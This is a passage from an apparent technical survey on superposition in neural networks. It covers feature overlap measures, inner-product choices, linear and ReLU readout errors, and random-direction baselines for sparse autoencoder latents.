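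*Spectral Superposition* uses 3,200 runs of the toy model to test whether trained models reach the bound. The runs had 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The total capacity was close to the number of dimensions throughout, though at high sparsity it fell slightly short and a few features spread over several eigenspaces. Random unit directions would reach about 99 percent of the bound with 16 dimensions but only about 67 percent with 512, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training at 16 dimensions and stronger evidence at 512.

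The frame operator also loses information that the Gram matrix keeps. Two triangles in orthogonal planes both have the eigenvalue 1.5, so all six features fall into one four-dimensional eigenspace, although the two triangles do not interfere. The pentagon and the five-feature arrangement in which two directions coincide both have a frame operator of 2.5 times the identity. *Spectral Superposition* therefore identifies shapes in a second step, by comparing the eigenspaces of each group's Gram matrix with those of known symmetric arrangements. The paper verifies saturation only in toy models. According to the paper, nobody has yet directly measured whether features in larger models each lie in a single eigenspace.

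### When the angles change as well

Rotating the activation space or rescaling it as a whole leaves cosine similarities and capacities alone. Other linear maps do not, and a network can often undo them just as easily. Suppose that one layer multiplies its activations by an invertible matrix A, so that W becomes AW. If the next layer's readout V becomes A^{-T} V, where A^{-T} is the transpose of the inverse of A, then

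(A^{-T} V)^T (AW) = V^T A^{-1} A W = V^T W.

Suppose two features have the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are read out along those same directions. Applying the shear A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] leaves the first direction at (1, 0) and moves the second to (1, 1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.71, and their capacities fall from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.8. The readout directions become (1, −1) and (0, 1), so every reading is the same as before.

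With feature values of 3 and 1, the activation vector is now 3(1, 0) + 1(1, 1) = (4, 1). The new readout returns the correct values, 4 − 1 = 3 and 1, while a tied readout would return 4 and 5. V^T W is still the identity matrix, so the network's readout has no cross-talk, even though the Gram matrix suggests serious interference.

Feature directions and readout directions therefore change in different ways. Before the shear, the first feature's direction and its readout direction were identical, but afterwards their cosine similarity is 0.71. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, warn against treating the two as interchangeable just because both are lists of numbers of the same length. Researchers often do this when they compare a probe, which is a trained readout direction, with a vector they add to the activations.

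Whether a network has this freedom depends on where the analyst reads the activations. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the weights after it cannot undo a general shear applied before it. A transformer's attention layers do allow a shear, because they compare queries with keys by inner product. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix A and all keys by A^{-T} leaves the output and the residual stream (the running vector that successive layers read and add to) unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that this freedom rules out claims about angles between keys but not claims about angles in the residual stream.

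The final layer of a language model has the same freedom. The model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of a context vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding vector. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that applying any invertible matrix A to the unembedding vectors and A^{-T} to the context vectors leaves these probabilities unchanged.

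The choice can have practical consequences. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in language models, discards stored keys according to their cosine similarities. Yao and colleagues point out that such a rule can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. They dispute only the idea that cosine similarities explain why the method works.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one set of weights, and that the angles in those weights are facts about the network people actually use. They answer that these angles describe both the network and the way it was trained, and that anyone who generalises from them must first show that they are stable across training runs.

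Scherlis and colleagues propose an alternative capacity that survives the shear. They first rotate and stretch the space until the directions spread evenly, a step known as whitening, and then take each feature's squared length. In the notation used here this is

C̃_i = w_i^T F^{-1} w_i,

provided that F is invertible. Replacing W with AW cancels A from the formula. The table compares the measures on the pentagon, with w_1 = (1, 0) and the same shear as above.

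| Measure | Original | All directions doubled | Only w_1 doubled | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features per dimension, ‖W‖_F²/m | 2.5 | 10 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Total squared overlap | 7.5 | 120 | 16.5 | 29.4 |
| Cosine similarity of w_1 and w_2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Capacity of feature 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Total capacity | 2 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.52 |
| Whitened capacity of feature 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

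The whitened version is stable in this way because it ignores how close two directions are. Two unit directions in a plane each have a whitened capacity of 1 even if they are only one degree apart, because a linear readout can separate them perfectly. At zero degrees, each value drops to 1/2. A small amount of noise would make the readout unreliable well before the angle reached zero. The ordinary capacity reflects this problem better, since it is already about 0.50 at one degree. The whitened capacities also always add up to the rank, so their total does not show how the directions are arranged. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which version is more useful in realistic models.

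### Choosing an inner product

Whitening amounts to replacing the usual inner product with another one. Any symmetric matrix B with positive eigenvalues defines an inner product x^T B y, which in turn defines lengths and angles. For the sheared pair (1, 0) and (1, 1), B = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] gives an inner product of 0, so the two directions are orthogonal again.

For any set of up to m linearly independent directions, there is an inner product that makes them all orthogonal. Finding that a few features are orthogonal is therefore informative only if the researchers chose B for a reason other than making those features orthogonal. No choice of B can remove superposition, though, because at most m directions can be mutually orthogonal under any inner product.

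The best-known proposal is the causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. It applies to the final layer of a language model and relies on pairs of causally separable concepts, which can vary independently. For example, a word's language and its grammatical number are causally separable because both English and French words can be singular or plural. The proposal requires an inner product under which the directions of any two such concepts are orthogonal. A direction that strengthens one concept should then not affect the other.

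In practice, researchers compute the covariance matrix Σ of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary and use its inverse as B. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the equivalent method of multiplying each unembedding vector by Σ^{-1/2} and taking ordinary inner products. If A changes the unembedding vectors, Σ changes with them, and the causal inner products stay the same.

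For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens and two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). The tokens' unembedding vectors are the four combinations ±(1, 0) ± (1, 1). Their covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and its inverse is the matrix B above, so the two concepts are orthogonal under B, as they should be.

The result depends on the concepts being uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Suppose instead that the vocabulary has eight tokens: three with both concepts positive, three with both negative, and one for each mixed combination. The concepts are still causally separable, because all four combinations exist. But their correlation is now 0.5, and the same recipe gives their directions a cosine similarity of −0.5. The recipe also counts every token once, so a rare token gets as much weight as "the".

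Some evidence favours whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that when sparse autoencoders were trained on unembedding vectors without whitening, the latents had no coherent meaning that the researchers could see from examples. This suggests that the usual inner product is a poor choice for those vectors, but not that the causal one is uniquely right.

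The orthogonality that Park, Choe and Veitch reported is weaker evidence than it appears. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found it almost everywhere they looked, including in places where it should not occur. High dimension explains part of this, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Whitening can add more orthogonality. In the extreme case, where it uses the spread of no more than m independent directions, it makes those directions exactly orthogonal whatever they represent. A convincing test would have to show that causally separable concepts are closer to orthogonal than arbitrary directions after the same whitening.

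Park, Veitch and two co-authors have since argued in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) that no single inner product is enough. They measure the distance between two context vectors by how much the model's predicted probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small step in the context vector, this amounts to an inner product whose matrix B is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. The covariance weights each token by its current probability, so B changes from one context to the next.

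In the four-token example, the step (1, −1) in the context vector raises the scores of tokens with the first concept, and the step (0, 1) raises the scores of tokens with the second. If the model gives all four tokens equal probability, the two steps are orthogonal. If it gives probability 3/8 each to the token with both concepts and the token with neither, and 1/8 each to the other two, the cosine similarity between the steps is 0.5. In this geometry, the overlap between two directions depends on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens.

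Steering usually adds a probe direction to the context vector. Park, Nief and colleagues instead add the direction to the average unembedding vector that the model predicts, then look for the context vector that produces the new average. They prove that the least disruptive change to the probabilities that moves the probe's reading to a given target, if one exists, has this form. In the language model Gemma-3-4B, they steered from base verbs such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains". The usual method raised the probability of unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, while theirs moved probability directly between the verb forms.

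The proof assumes a correct probe for the concept, which is often hard to find. It also applies directly only to vectors that feed into a softmax, so it doesn't provide an inner product for the activations of earlier layers.

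## From overlapping directions to errors in reading features

Any inner product describes only the feature directions, but the error that overlap causes in reading a feature also depends on the readout and on which features occur together. Two networks with the same Gram matrix can therefore have very different errors, as can two readouts of the same network.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, an antipodal pair with W = [1, −1], so h = f_1 − f_2. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

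The readings ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are wrong only when both features are present. In that case h is 0, so both readings are 0 instead of 1. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error of each reading is p².

A rare feature has little variance to begin with, so a small squared error may not mean much. The coefficient of determination corrects for this:

R_i² = 1 − E[(f_i − f'_i)²] / Var(f_i),

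where f'_i is the reading of feature i. A perfect reading has an R² of 1, always guessing the feature's average gives 0, and anything worse than that guess gives a negative value. Here the variance is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

A linear readout can only multiply h by a constant and add an offset. The best one has an R² equal to the squared correlation between the feature and h, which is 0.5 because each feature contributes half of the variance of h. The probability p cancels, so making the features sparser doesn't improve R². At p = 0.1, the best linear readout of feature 1 is 0.5h + 0.1. It gives 0.6 when only feature 1 is present, −0.4 when only feature 2 is present, and 0.1 otherwise.

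Above p = 1/3, the linear readout has a higher R² than the ReLU readout, and at p = 0.5 the ReLU readout does no better than guessing the average. But for rare features, a linear probe trained on this network would have an R² of 0.5, even though the ReLU readout recovers the feature almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues warn that a low linear score does not show that a feature is missing from the representation.

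### The error of a linear readout

For linear readouts there is an exact formula for the error. Let the columns of V be the readout directions, and let M = V^T W. In row i of M − I, the diagonal entry is the error in the strength of the signal, and the other entries are the cross-talk coefficients. If the features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ_f, and the unexplained part ξ of the activation vector is independent of them with mean zero and covariance Σ_ξ, the total expected squared error is

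E‖V^T h − f‖² = tr((M − I) Σ_f (M − I)^T) + tr(V^T Σ_ξ V),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Features with a nonzero mean fit the formula once a constant offset has removed the means.

The second term penalises long readout directions. For two unit directions one degree apart, a readout that removes all cross-talk needs directions of length 57, which multiply the variance of any noise by about 3,300. Noise with a variance of 0.001 in every direction would then add error with a variance of about 3.3 to each reading, more than three times the variance of a feature scaled to variance one.

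If there is no noise and the features are uncorrelated with variance one, the error is ‖M − I‖_F². A tied readout has M = W^T W, so its error is the norm from the earlier section. For unit directions that meet the lower bound on total overlap, this error is d(d − m)/m, or 7.5 for the pentagon. That is worse than always guessing each feature's average, which gives an error of 5, one for each feature.

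An untied readout can have a lower error than the tied one. M has a rank of at most m, and the squared distance between the d-by-d identity matrix and any matrix of rank m is at least d − m. The lowest linear error for the pentagon is therefore 5 − 2 = 3, summed over its five features. Multiplying the tied readout by m/d = 0.4 achieves this minimum. The signal shrinks to 0.4 f_i, which adds (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 to the error per feature, and the cross-talk adds 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.24. The total is 0.6 per feature, compared with 1.5 for the tied readout.

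For any unit-norm tight frame of d features in m dimensions, the tied error is d/m times the best untied error. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the tied error is 28,672 and the best untied error is 3,584, a ratio of 8. One line in the survey by Shi and colleagues gives the tied error as (d − m)/m, which is the error per feature. Their derivation and their ratio of d/m both require the total, d(d − m)/m.

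The best untied error is d − m whenever the feature directions span the space, whether or not they form a tight frame. Five features in a plane have a total error of 3 if they form a pentagon, if two of their directions coincide, or if two features have orthogonal directions and the other three have none. The total therefore does not measure overlap. The arrangement affects only how the total is divided among the features. Each feature has an error of 0.6 in the pentagon, while in the last arrangement the two features with directions have errors of 0 and the other three have errors of 1.

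For uncorrelated features without noise, the whitened capacity from the previous section equals the R² of a feature's best linear reading, and the ordinary capacity equals the R² of its tied reading at the best scale. Both are 0.4 for the pentagon.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

The ReLU does better than any linear readout on rare features because it removes one of two kinds of error. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe both in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using a pair of features A and B. Alternating interference occurs when only one feature is present and the network has to distinguish A from B. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and the network has to distinguish the combination from something else, such as A at twice its normal strength.

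Suppose the unit directions for features A and B have an inner product of 0.5. The reading along A's direction is 1 when only A is present, 0.5 when only B is present, and 1.5 when both are. To remove the alternating interference, the network only has to separate the reading of 1 from the reading of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5, applying a ReLU and doubling the result gives 1 for A alone and 0 for B alone. With both present, it gives 2 instead of the correct 1. To fix this, the readout would also have to level off above a certain point, which a ReLU does not do.

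If two features are each active independently with probability p, alternating interference can occur on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of inputs, which is nearly proportional to p when the features are rare. Simultaneous interference can occur on a fraction p² of inputs.

The gain from representing a feature is also proportional to p. When features become ten times rarer, both the gain and the harm from alternating interference fall to about a tenth, so their ratio hardly changes. The harm from simultaneous interference falls to a hundredth. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition. Their inference applies to readouts that can filter out alternating interference. A linear readout can't filter it out, so its R² in the antipodal example stayed at 0.5 at every p.

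If the two features in the antipodal example have correlation ρ, each ReLU reading still fails exactly when both features are present, so its mean squared error is the probability that both are present. The ReLU readout then has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p) − ρ, and the best linear readout has an R² of (1 − ρ)/2. The directions are 1 and −1 in every row of the table.

| How the two features occur | Both present | R² with ReLU | Best linear R² |
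|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Independent, p = 0.1 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Independent, p = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of 0.5, p = 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never together, p = 0.1 | 0% | 1 | 0.56 |

The last row describes features such as fixed phrases. Gurnee and colleagues point out that "social security" and "prime factors" cannot occur at the same place in a text, so features for the two phrases never interfere at the same time. They argue that features with continuous values are harder to store in superposition, because a weak value of one feature can look like a strong value of another. In the pentagon with unit directions and no offset, a feature present at 0.31 gives the same reading as an absent feature whose neighbour is present at 1.

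The same split explains why the pentagon does poorly with a linear readout but well in the toy model. With the squared length of 1.45 and offset of −0.45 calculated earlier, the ReLU readout is exact whenever only one feature is present, at value 1. If the features are binary, independent and present 5 percent of the time, errors occur only on the 2.3 percent of inputs with two or more features, and the R² is about 0.87. The best linear readout of the same five directions has an R² of 0.40.

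Some simultaneous interference comes from the readout, and some comes from a loss of information. Shi and colleagues illustrate the second kind with three unit directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one feature is present, a tied ReLU readout recovers its strength exactly. If two are present at value 1, the readout gives 0.5 for each. A different decoder could correct this if the features are binary, since every pair produces its own activation vector. If all three are present at the same strength, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none are present, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

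When many features are present at once, they can all contribute cross-talk. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), cross-talk can make an absent feature appear present in a linear readout, or distort the reading of a present one. Scaling up the activation vector doesn't help, because the signal and the cross-talk grow by the same factor. The readout can tell which features are present only if some threshold separates their readings from those of absent features.

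The coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between any two directions, gives a sufficient condition for distinguishing present features from absent ones. Suppose k binary features are present and all directions have length one. The reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for a present feature and at most kμ for an absent one, so a threshold can separate them if (2k − 1)μ < 1. If 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions had a coherence of 0.041, the minimum allowed by the Welch bound, this would guarantee correct readings with up to 12 features present. Readings might well be correct with more features present in practice, since positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

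In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that a linear readout needs more dimensions than decoders from compressed sensing. The number of dimensions needed for one fixed linear readout to recover every combination of k features to within a given error grows roughly as k², up to logarithmic factors. Compressed-sensing decoders, which solve an optimisation problem for each input, need a number proportional to k log(d/k), where d is the total number of features. For a fixed k, both numbers grow only logarithmically with d, so even a linear readout can handle exponentially many features if few are present at once. These guarantees cover the worst combination of features and assume well-chosen directions. A trained network can have a good average R² without a worst-case guarantee or well-chosen directions.

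### Defining superposition by overlap and recoverability

The definition by Elhage and colleagues, that W^T W is not invertible, also counts a network that simply drops some features. Prieto and colleagues propose a definition with two conditions, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if

1. every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other feature in the set, and
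2. a single decoder reads every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for some chosen tolerance ε.

A dropped feature fails both conditions because its direction has length zero. Two orthogonal features in a rotated layer fail the first condition, no matter how many neurons respond to both. Two independent features with the same direction fail the second condition unless the tolerance is very loose. Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach the required R² for it, and in non-linear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

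The antipodal pair satisfies the definition when p is at most ε/(1 + ε). With a tolerance ε of 0.2, the features can be present up to a sixth of the time. They are in non-linear superposition for any tolerance below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the linear readout also meets the tolerance, so the same features no longer count as being in non-linear superposition.

The second condition concerns an average over inputs, so a decoder can satisfy it while failing badly on rare combinations. The first condition has a different weakness because, as Shi and colleagues note, it doesn't require more features than dimensions. The shear from the previous section can therefore turn two orthogonal features into a pair that satisfies both conditions, without changing the function the network computes.

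### Packing degree and superposition benefit

Shi and colleagues turn the definition into a count. The packing degree of W is the size of the largest set of features that satisfies both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions:

κ_ε(W; Ψ) = (1/m) max |F|,

where F ranges over the qualifying sets and Ψ is the class of decoders allowed, such as all linear ones. A value above 1 means that the layer has more readable features than dimensions. Unlike the Frobenius ratio ‖W‖_F²/m, the packing degree does not change when every direction doubles in length, provided that the decoder can rescale its input.

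For the antipodal pair at p = 0.1, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed and the tolerance is 0.2. It drops to 0 if the decoder must be linear. It also drops to 0 if the tolerance is 0.1, because the best possible R² for each feature is 0.89, just below the required 0.9. Two orthogonal features in two dimensions also have a packing degree of 0, because they fail the overlap condition, so a value of 0 can occur when readings are perfect as well as when they are useless.

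A packing degree is meaningful only when the list of features, their joint distribution, the class of decoders and the tolerance are all fixed. The tolerance matters most for linear decoders. If the features are uncorrelated, their best linear R² values add up to at most m, so at most m/(1 − ε) features can qualify. The limit is 1.11 features per dimension at a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.5, which the antipodal pair reaches.

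The packing degree does not show whether sharing dimensions was worthwhile. For this, Shi and colleagues define the superposition benefit, which compares W with the best alternative that has no overlap:

S(W) = min R*(W') − R*(W).

R* is the total squared error with the best decoder in the chosen class. The minimum is over all matrices W' of the same size whose directions are orthogonal or zero, so at most m features have a nonzero direction. A positive benefit means that W has a smaller error than any such W'.

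In the antipodal example, the alternative is to store one feature exactly and drop the other. If the decoder reads the dropped feature as 0, the error is p. The antipodal readings have a total error of 2p², which is lower by p − 2p², or 0.08 at p = 0.1. Shi and colleagues caution that this difference is not the superposition benefit, because neither decoder is the best available. The best guess for the dropped feature is its average, which lowers that error from 0.1 to 0.09. The antipodal readout also improves slightly if it returns 0.012 instead of 0 when h is zero, because both features are present on 1.2 percent of those inputs. Its total error is then 0.0198, so the benefit is 0.09 − 0.0198, or 0.070.

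With linear decoders, the benefit in this example is exactly zero. The antipodal pair has an error of 0.045 per feature, for a total of 0.09, the same as dropping one feature. The benefit is also zero for any number of uncorrelated features with equal variance, because the lowest error a linear decoder can achieve depends only on d, m and that variance.

With a nonlinear readout, superposition usually seems to give a net benefit when features are sparse. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses independent, rarely present features that are all alike, in the limit where many are present at once but still only a small fraction of the total. If a model starts with one feature per dimension, the gain from representing a few more is much greater than the loss from the added cross-talk. The paper concludes that avoiding superposition is never optimal in this setting.

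### When overlap improves a reading

When features are correlated, overlap can improve the readings, even with a linear readout, whereas in the cases so far it was at best harmless. Suppose two features have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.8, and must share one dimension. The table compares three arrangements with the same value of ‖W^T W − I‖_F².

| W | Total squared overlap | ‖W^T W − I‖_F² | Best linear error |
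|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| [0.71, 0.71] | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| [0.71, −0.71] | 0.5 | 1 | 1.80 |

The first arrangement stores one feature and predicts the other from it. The second stores their sum, and the third stores their difference, which is nearly always close to zero. If the features were uncorrelated, all three errors would be 1. Because they are correlated, the second arrangement has a superposition benefit of 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16 for linear decoders, even though it has more overlap than the first.

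Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and explain it with the optimal linear autoencoder, whose matrix W^T W projects the features onto the m combinations with the most variance, the principal components. If the data vary only along those combinations, the reconstruction is exact. Feature i's own direction then contributes ‖w_i‖² f_i to its reading, and cross-talk from the other features contributes the remaining (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i. With two identical features and W = [0.71, 0.71], each reading is half signal and half cross-talk, which add up to the correct value.

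They tested whether networks with a ReLU use the same trick by training the toy model on text. Each input records which of 10,000 words appear in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia, so the features are known but have realistic correlations. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the model barely reconstructed it. On held-out passages, the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5. In 81 percent of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words brought its reading closer to the correct value.

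The comparison somewhat overstates the help from other words. The model gives such words a negative offset to stop related passages from producing false readings, and this offset also lowers the reading of a word that appears alone. "Christmas", for example, reads only 0.2 by itself. Part of what "December" contributes makes up for an offset that exists because of words like "December". Still, if a reading is near zero without context and clearly informative with it, it cannot come from the word's own signal alone.

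In a second result, a linear decoder recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. The model had 1,000 dimensions, and twelve directions in that many dimensions are usually linearly independent, so a linear readout can separate them despite their overlap. The high R² therefore shows that the overlap did little harm, but it does not show whether the overlap helped.

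Prieto and colleagues also found both ways of handling interference in one model. With 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. In total, 4,595 words were readable, or about 5.7 per dimension, of which only 0.65 could be read linearly. In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, a ReLU model with fewer than six dimensions learned the same circular arrangement as a linear model. With six to ten dimensions, it formed antipodal pairs instead.

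Weight decay favours the constructive arrangement because that arrangement needs smaller weights. To filter out interference, a network needs feature directions of about length one, so ‖W‖_F² is roughly the number of represented features. The optimal linear projection has ‖W‖_F² = m, however many features it helps to reconstruct, so its Frobenius ratio ‖W‖_F²/m is exactly 1. A network that stores one feature in each dimension and ignores the rest has the same ratio.

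Sharing a direction is worthwhile for only some correlated features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features became orthogonal when there was room, moved close together when there was less, and merged into a single direction for their sum when there was too little. One experiment used three pairs of features. The two features in each pair always appeared together, but their values were unrelated. On very sparse inputs, the six directions formed a hexagon with each pair side by side. On denser inputs, each pair merged, and the readout could no longer separate its two features. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the data, since the differences within each pair, which merging discarded, carried a lot of variance in this experiment.

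Related words can also cluster together without being readable. In Prieto and colleagues' models, even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful groups, apparently because the model had learned which other words they appear with and little else about them. Their evidence comes from autoencoders with tied readouts, and they have no complete theory of when a network will filter out interference and when it will use it.

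A measure that adds up squared overlaps treats constructive interference as harmful. In the table above, total squared overlap ranks [1, 0] ahead of [0.71, 0.71], although the second has the smaller error. It also gives [0.71, 0.71] and [0.71, −0.71] the same score, although their errors differ by a factor of nine. Capacity has the same problem. The linear error formula avoids it by including the covariance Σ_f, so the same cross-talk coefficient can raise or lower the error. For a nonlinear readout, the equivalent is to measure R² on inputs where features occur together as they do in the data. The result then holds only for data with similar correlations. For example, a model that relies on "December" to read "Christmas" will do worse on texts that mention Christmas but not December.

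## Overlap between estimated feature directions in trained networks

Computing an R² score requires the features' true values, which researchers don't have for a language model. Instead, they choose a set of vectors as estimates of the feature directions and measure the angles between them. The results depend on which vectors they choose and are hard to interpret without comparing them to the angles between random vectors.

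### Vectors that stand in for features

A language model's unembedding vectors, one per token, are the easiest vectors to obtain because researchers can copy them from its output matrix without estimating anything. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 of them in 768 dimensions. Using them as the columns of W assumes that each token is a feature and limits the analysis to the final layer.

Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector changes the cosines between them but not the model's output, because it changes every token's score by the same amount and the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose a shared component makes up 10 percent of each vector's squared length and the rest is random. In 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is then 0.105, compared with 0.036 without the shared component. Subtracting the average vector first removes this effect, but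 the cosines still depend on the choice of inner product.

Probes can estimate directions for more abstract features if someone has named the features and labelled examples of them. The directions depend on the type of probe. One common method subtracts the average activation without the feature from the average activation with it. Suppose two features have orthogonal unit directions w_1 and w_2, each is present half the time, and each is present in 75 percent of the cases where the other is. The method gives w_1 + 0.5w_2 for the first feature and 0.5w_1 + w_2 for the second. These estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the true value is 0.

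A regression probe avoids this error but estimates a readout direction instead of a feature direction. In the earlier sheared example, the feature directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, while the readout directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) have a cosine of −0.71. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features because it shows that a property is readable but not that the network uses it.

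Most measurements of overlap inside a network use the decoders of sparse autoencoders, because the autoencoders need no labels and return thousands of directions at once. These measurements assume that each latent corresponds to one feature and that its decoder direction is the feature's direction. The next sections cover how often these assumptions fail. Even if every direction were correct, features missing from the dictionary could hide much of the overlap, as in the pentagon with two features missing.

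### Typical and worst-case overlap

For d directions of length one, the mean squared cosine is the total squared overlap divided by the number of ordered pairs:

q = Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² / (d(d − 1)).

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) calls this quantity the mean self-coherence. Its square root, the root-mean-square cosine, describes the overlap of a typical pair. With 16,384 latents there are 268 million ordered pairs, but *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that q can be computed from the singular values σ_k of the decoder matrix, without comparing the pairs individually, as q = (Σ_k σ_k⁴ − d)/(d(d − 1)).

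The maximum cosine of a direction is its overlap with its closest partner,

μ_i = max_{j≠i} |w_i · w_j|,

and the mean maximum cosine is the average of μ_i over all directions. It describes the worst partner of a typical direction. The largest μ_i is the coherence, which describes only the worst pair in the whole set.

The mean squared cosine is 0.375 for both the pentagon and the earlier five-feature arrangement in which two directions coincide. The mean maximum cosine is 0.81 for the pentagon and 0.92 for the other arrangement.

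In large dictionaries the two measures can differ much more. Replacing half of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions with exact copies of the other half raises the root-mean-square cosine only from 0.036 to 0.037, because each direction has just one duplicate among the 16,383 others. The same change raises the mean maximum cosine from about 0.15 to 1.

The mean squared cosine, q, limits how many close pairs there can be. By Markov's inequality, which *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* applies to decoders, at most a fraction q/τ² of pairs can have an absolute cosine of τ or more. For q = 0.0013 and τ = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 percent of pairs, which would still allow 16,384 latents an average of 85 close partners each. The paper also derives a bound that weights latents by their energy, which is useful because an unweighted average counts a latent that never activates as much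 as any other.

### What random directions would give

The earlier capacity calculation for random directions used their mean squared cosine, 1/m. Rotating the space so that the first vector lies along a coordinate axis makes the cosine equal to one coordinate of the second vector. That vector's m squared coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each averages 1/m. In 768 dimensions, this gives a root-mean-square cosine of 0.036. The Welch bound for 16,384 directions is 0.035, so the mean squared cosine of random directions is within about 5 percent of the lowest possible value.

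The largest cosine needs a different baseline, because each direction has thousands of chances to find a close partner. If F(t) is the probability that two random directions have a cosine of at most t in size, the expected maximum for one direction among d is approximately

∫_0^1 (1 − F(t)^{d−1}) dt.

Among d = 16,384 random directions in m = 768 dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its closest partner is about 0.15. The simpler formula √(2 ln d / m) gives 0.16. Both values are about four times the cosine of a typical pair.

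| Directions | Dimensions | Welch bound | Root-mean-square cosine, random | Mean maximum cosine, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.14 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.083 |

The mean maximum cosine depends much less on the number of directions than on the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2, going from 100,000 to 10 million directions raises it only from 0.16 to 0.19. Ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, about the width of the largest open models of recent years, have a mean maximum cosine about half that of 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions. An artificial test set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions therefore has closer worst-case pairs than a large language model would have with trillions of randomly placed features.

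That comparison concerns pairs of features, but the cross-talk in a reading also depends on how many features are present at once. If k features are present with value 1 and all directions are random in m dimensions, the reading of an absent feature has a root-mean-square error of √(k/m). With 100 features present, this error is 0.36 in 768 dimensions and 0.11 in 8,192. With 1,000 features present in 8,192 dimensions, it is 0.35, almost as large as with 100 features in 768 dimensions.

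Random placement is close to optimal for the mean squared cosine, but other arrangements can have a much smaller largest cosine. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds up to m² + m directions from the m coordinate axes and the sign patterns of an error-correcting code. In 1,024 dimensions that is about a million directions, and no two of them have a cosine above about 0.06. For a million random directions, each direction's largest cosine with any other would average 0.16, and the largest over all pairs would be about 0.22. The Welch lower bound on the largest cosine is 0.031.

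For trillions of directions, the lower bounds say less. *Superposition Without Interference?* lists a whole family of Welch bounds, one for each whole number s:

(1/d²) Σ_{i,j} |w_i · w_j|^{2s} ≥ 1 / C(m + s − 1, s),

where C(a, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from a, and the sum includes the diagonal. The bound used so far is the case s = 1. For 10 trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, the strongest bound on the largest cosine comes from s = 3 and is 0.015, compared with 0.083 for the closest partner of a typical random direction. These bounds alone don't settle how much a clever arrangement could gain at that size.

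### Overlap between sparse autoencoder latents

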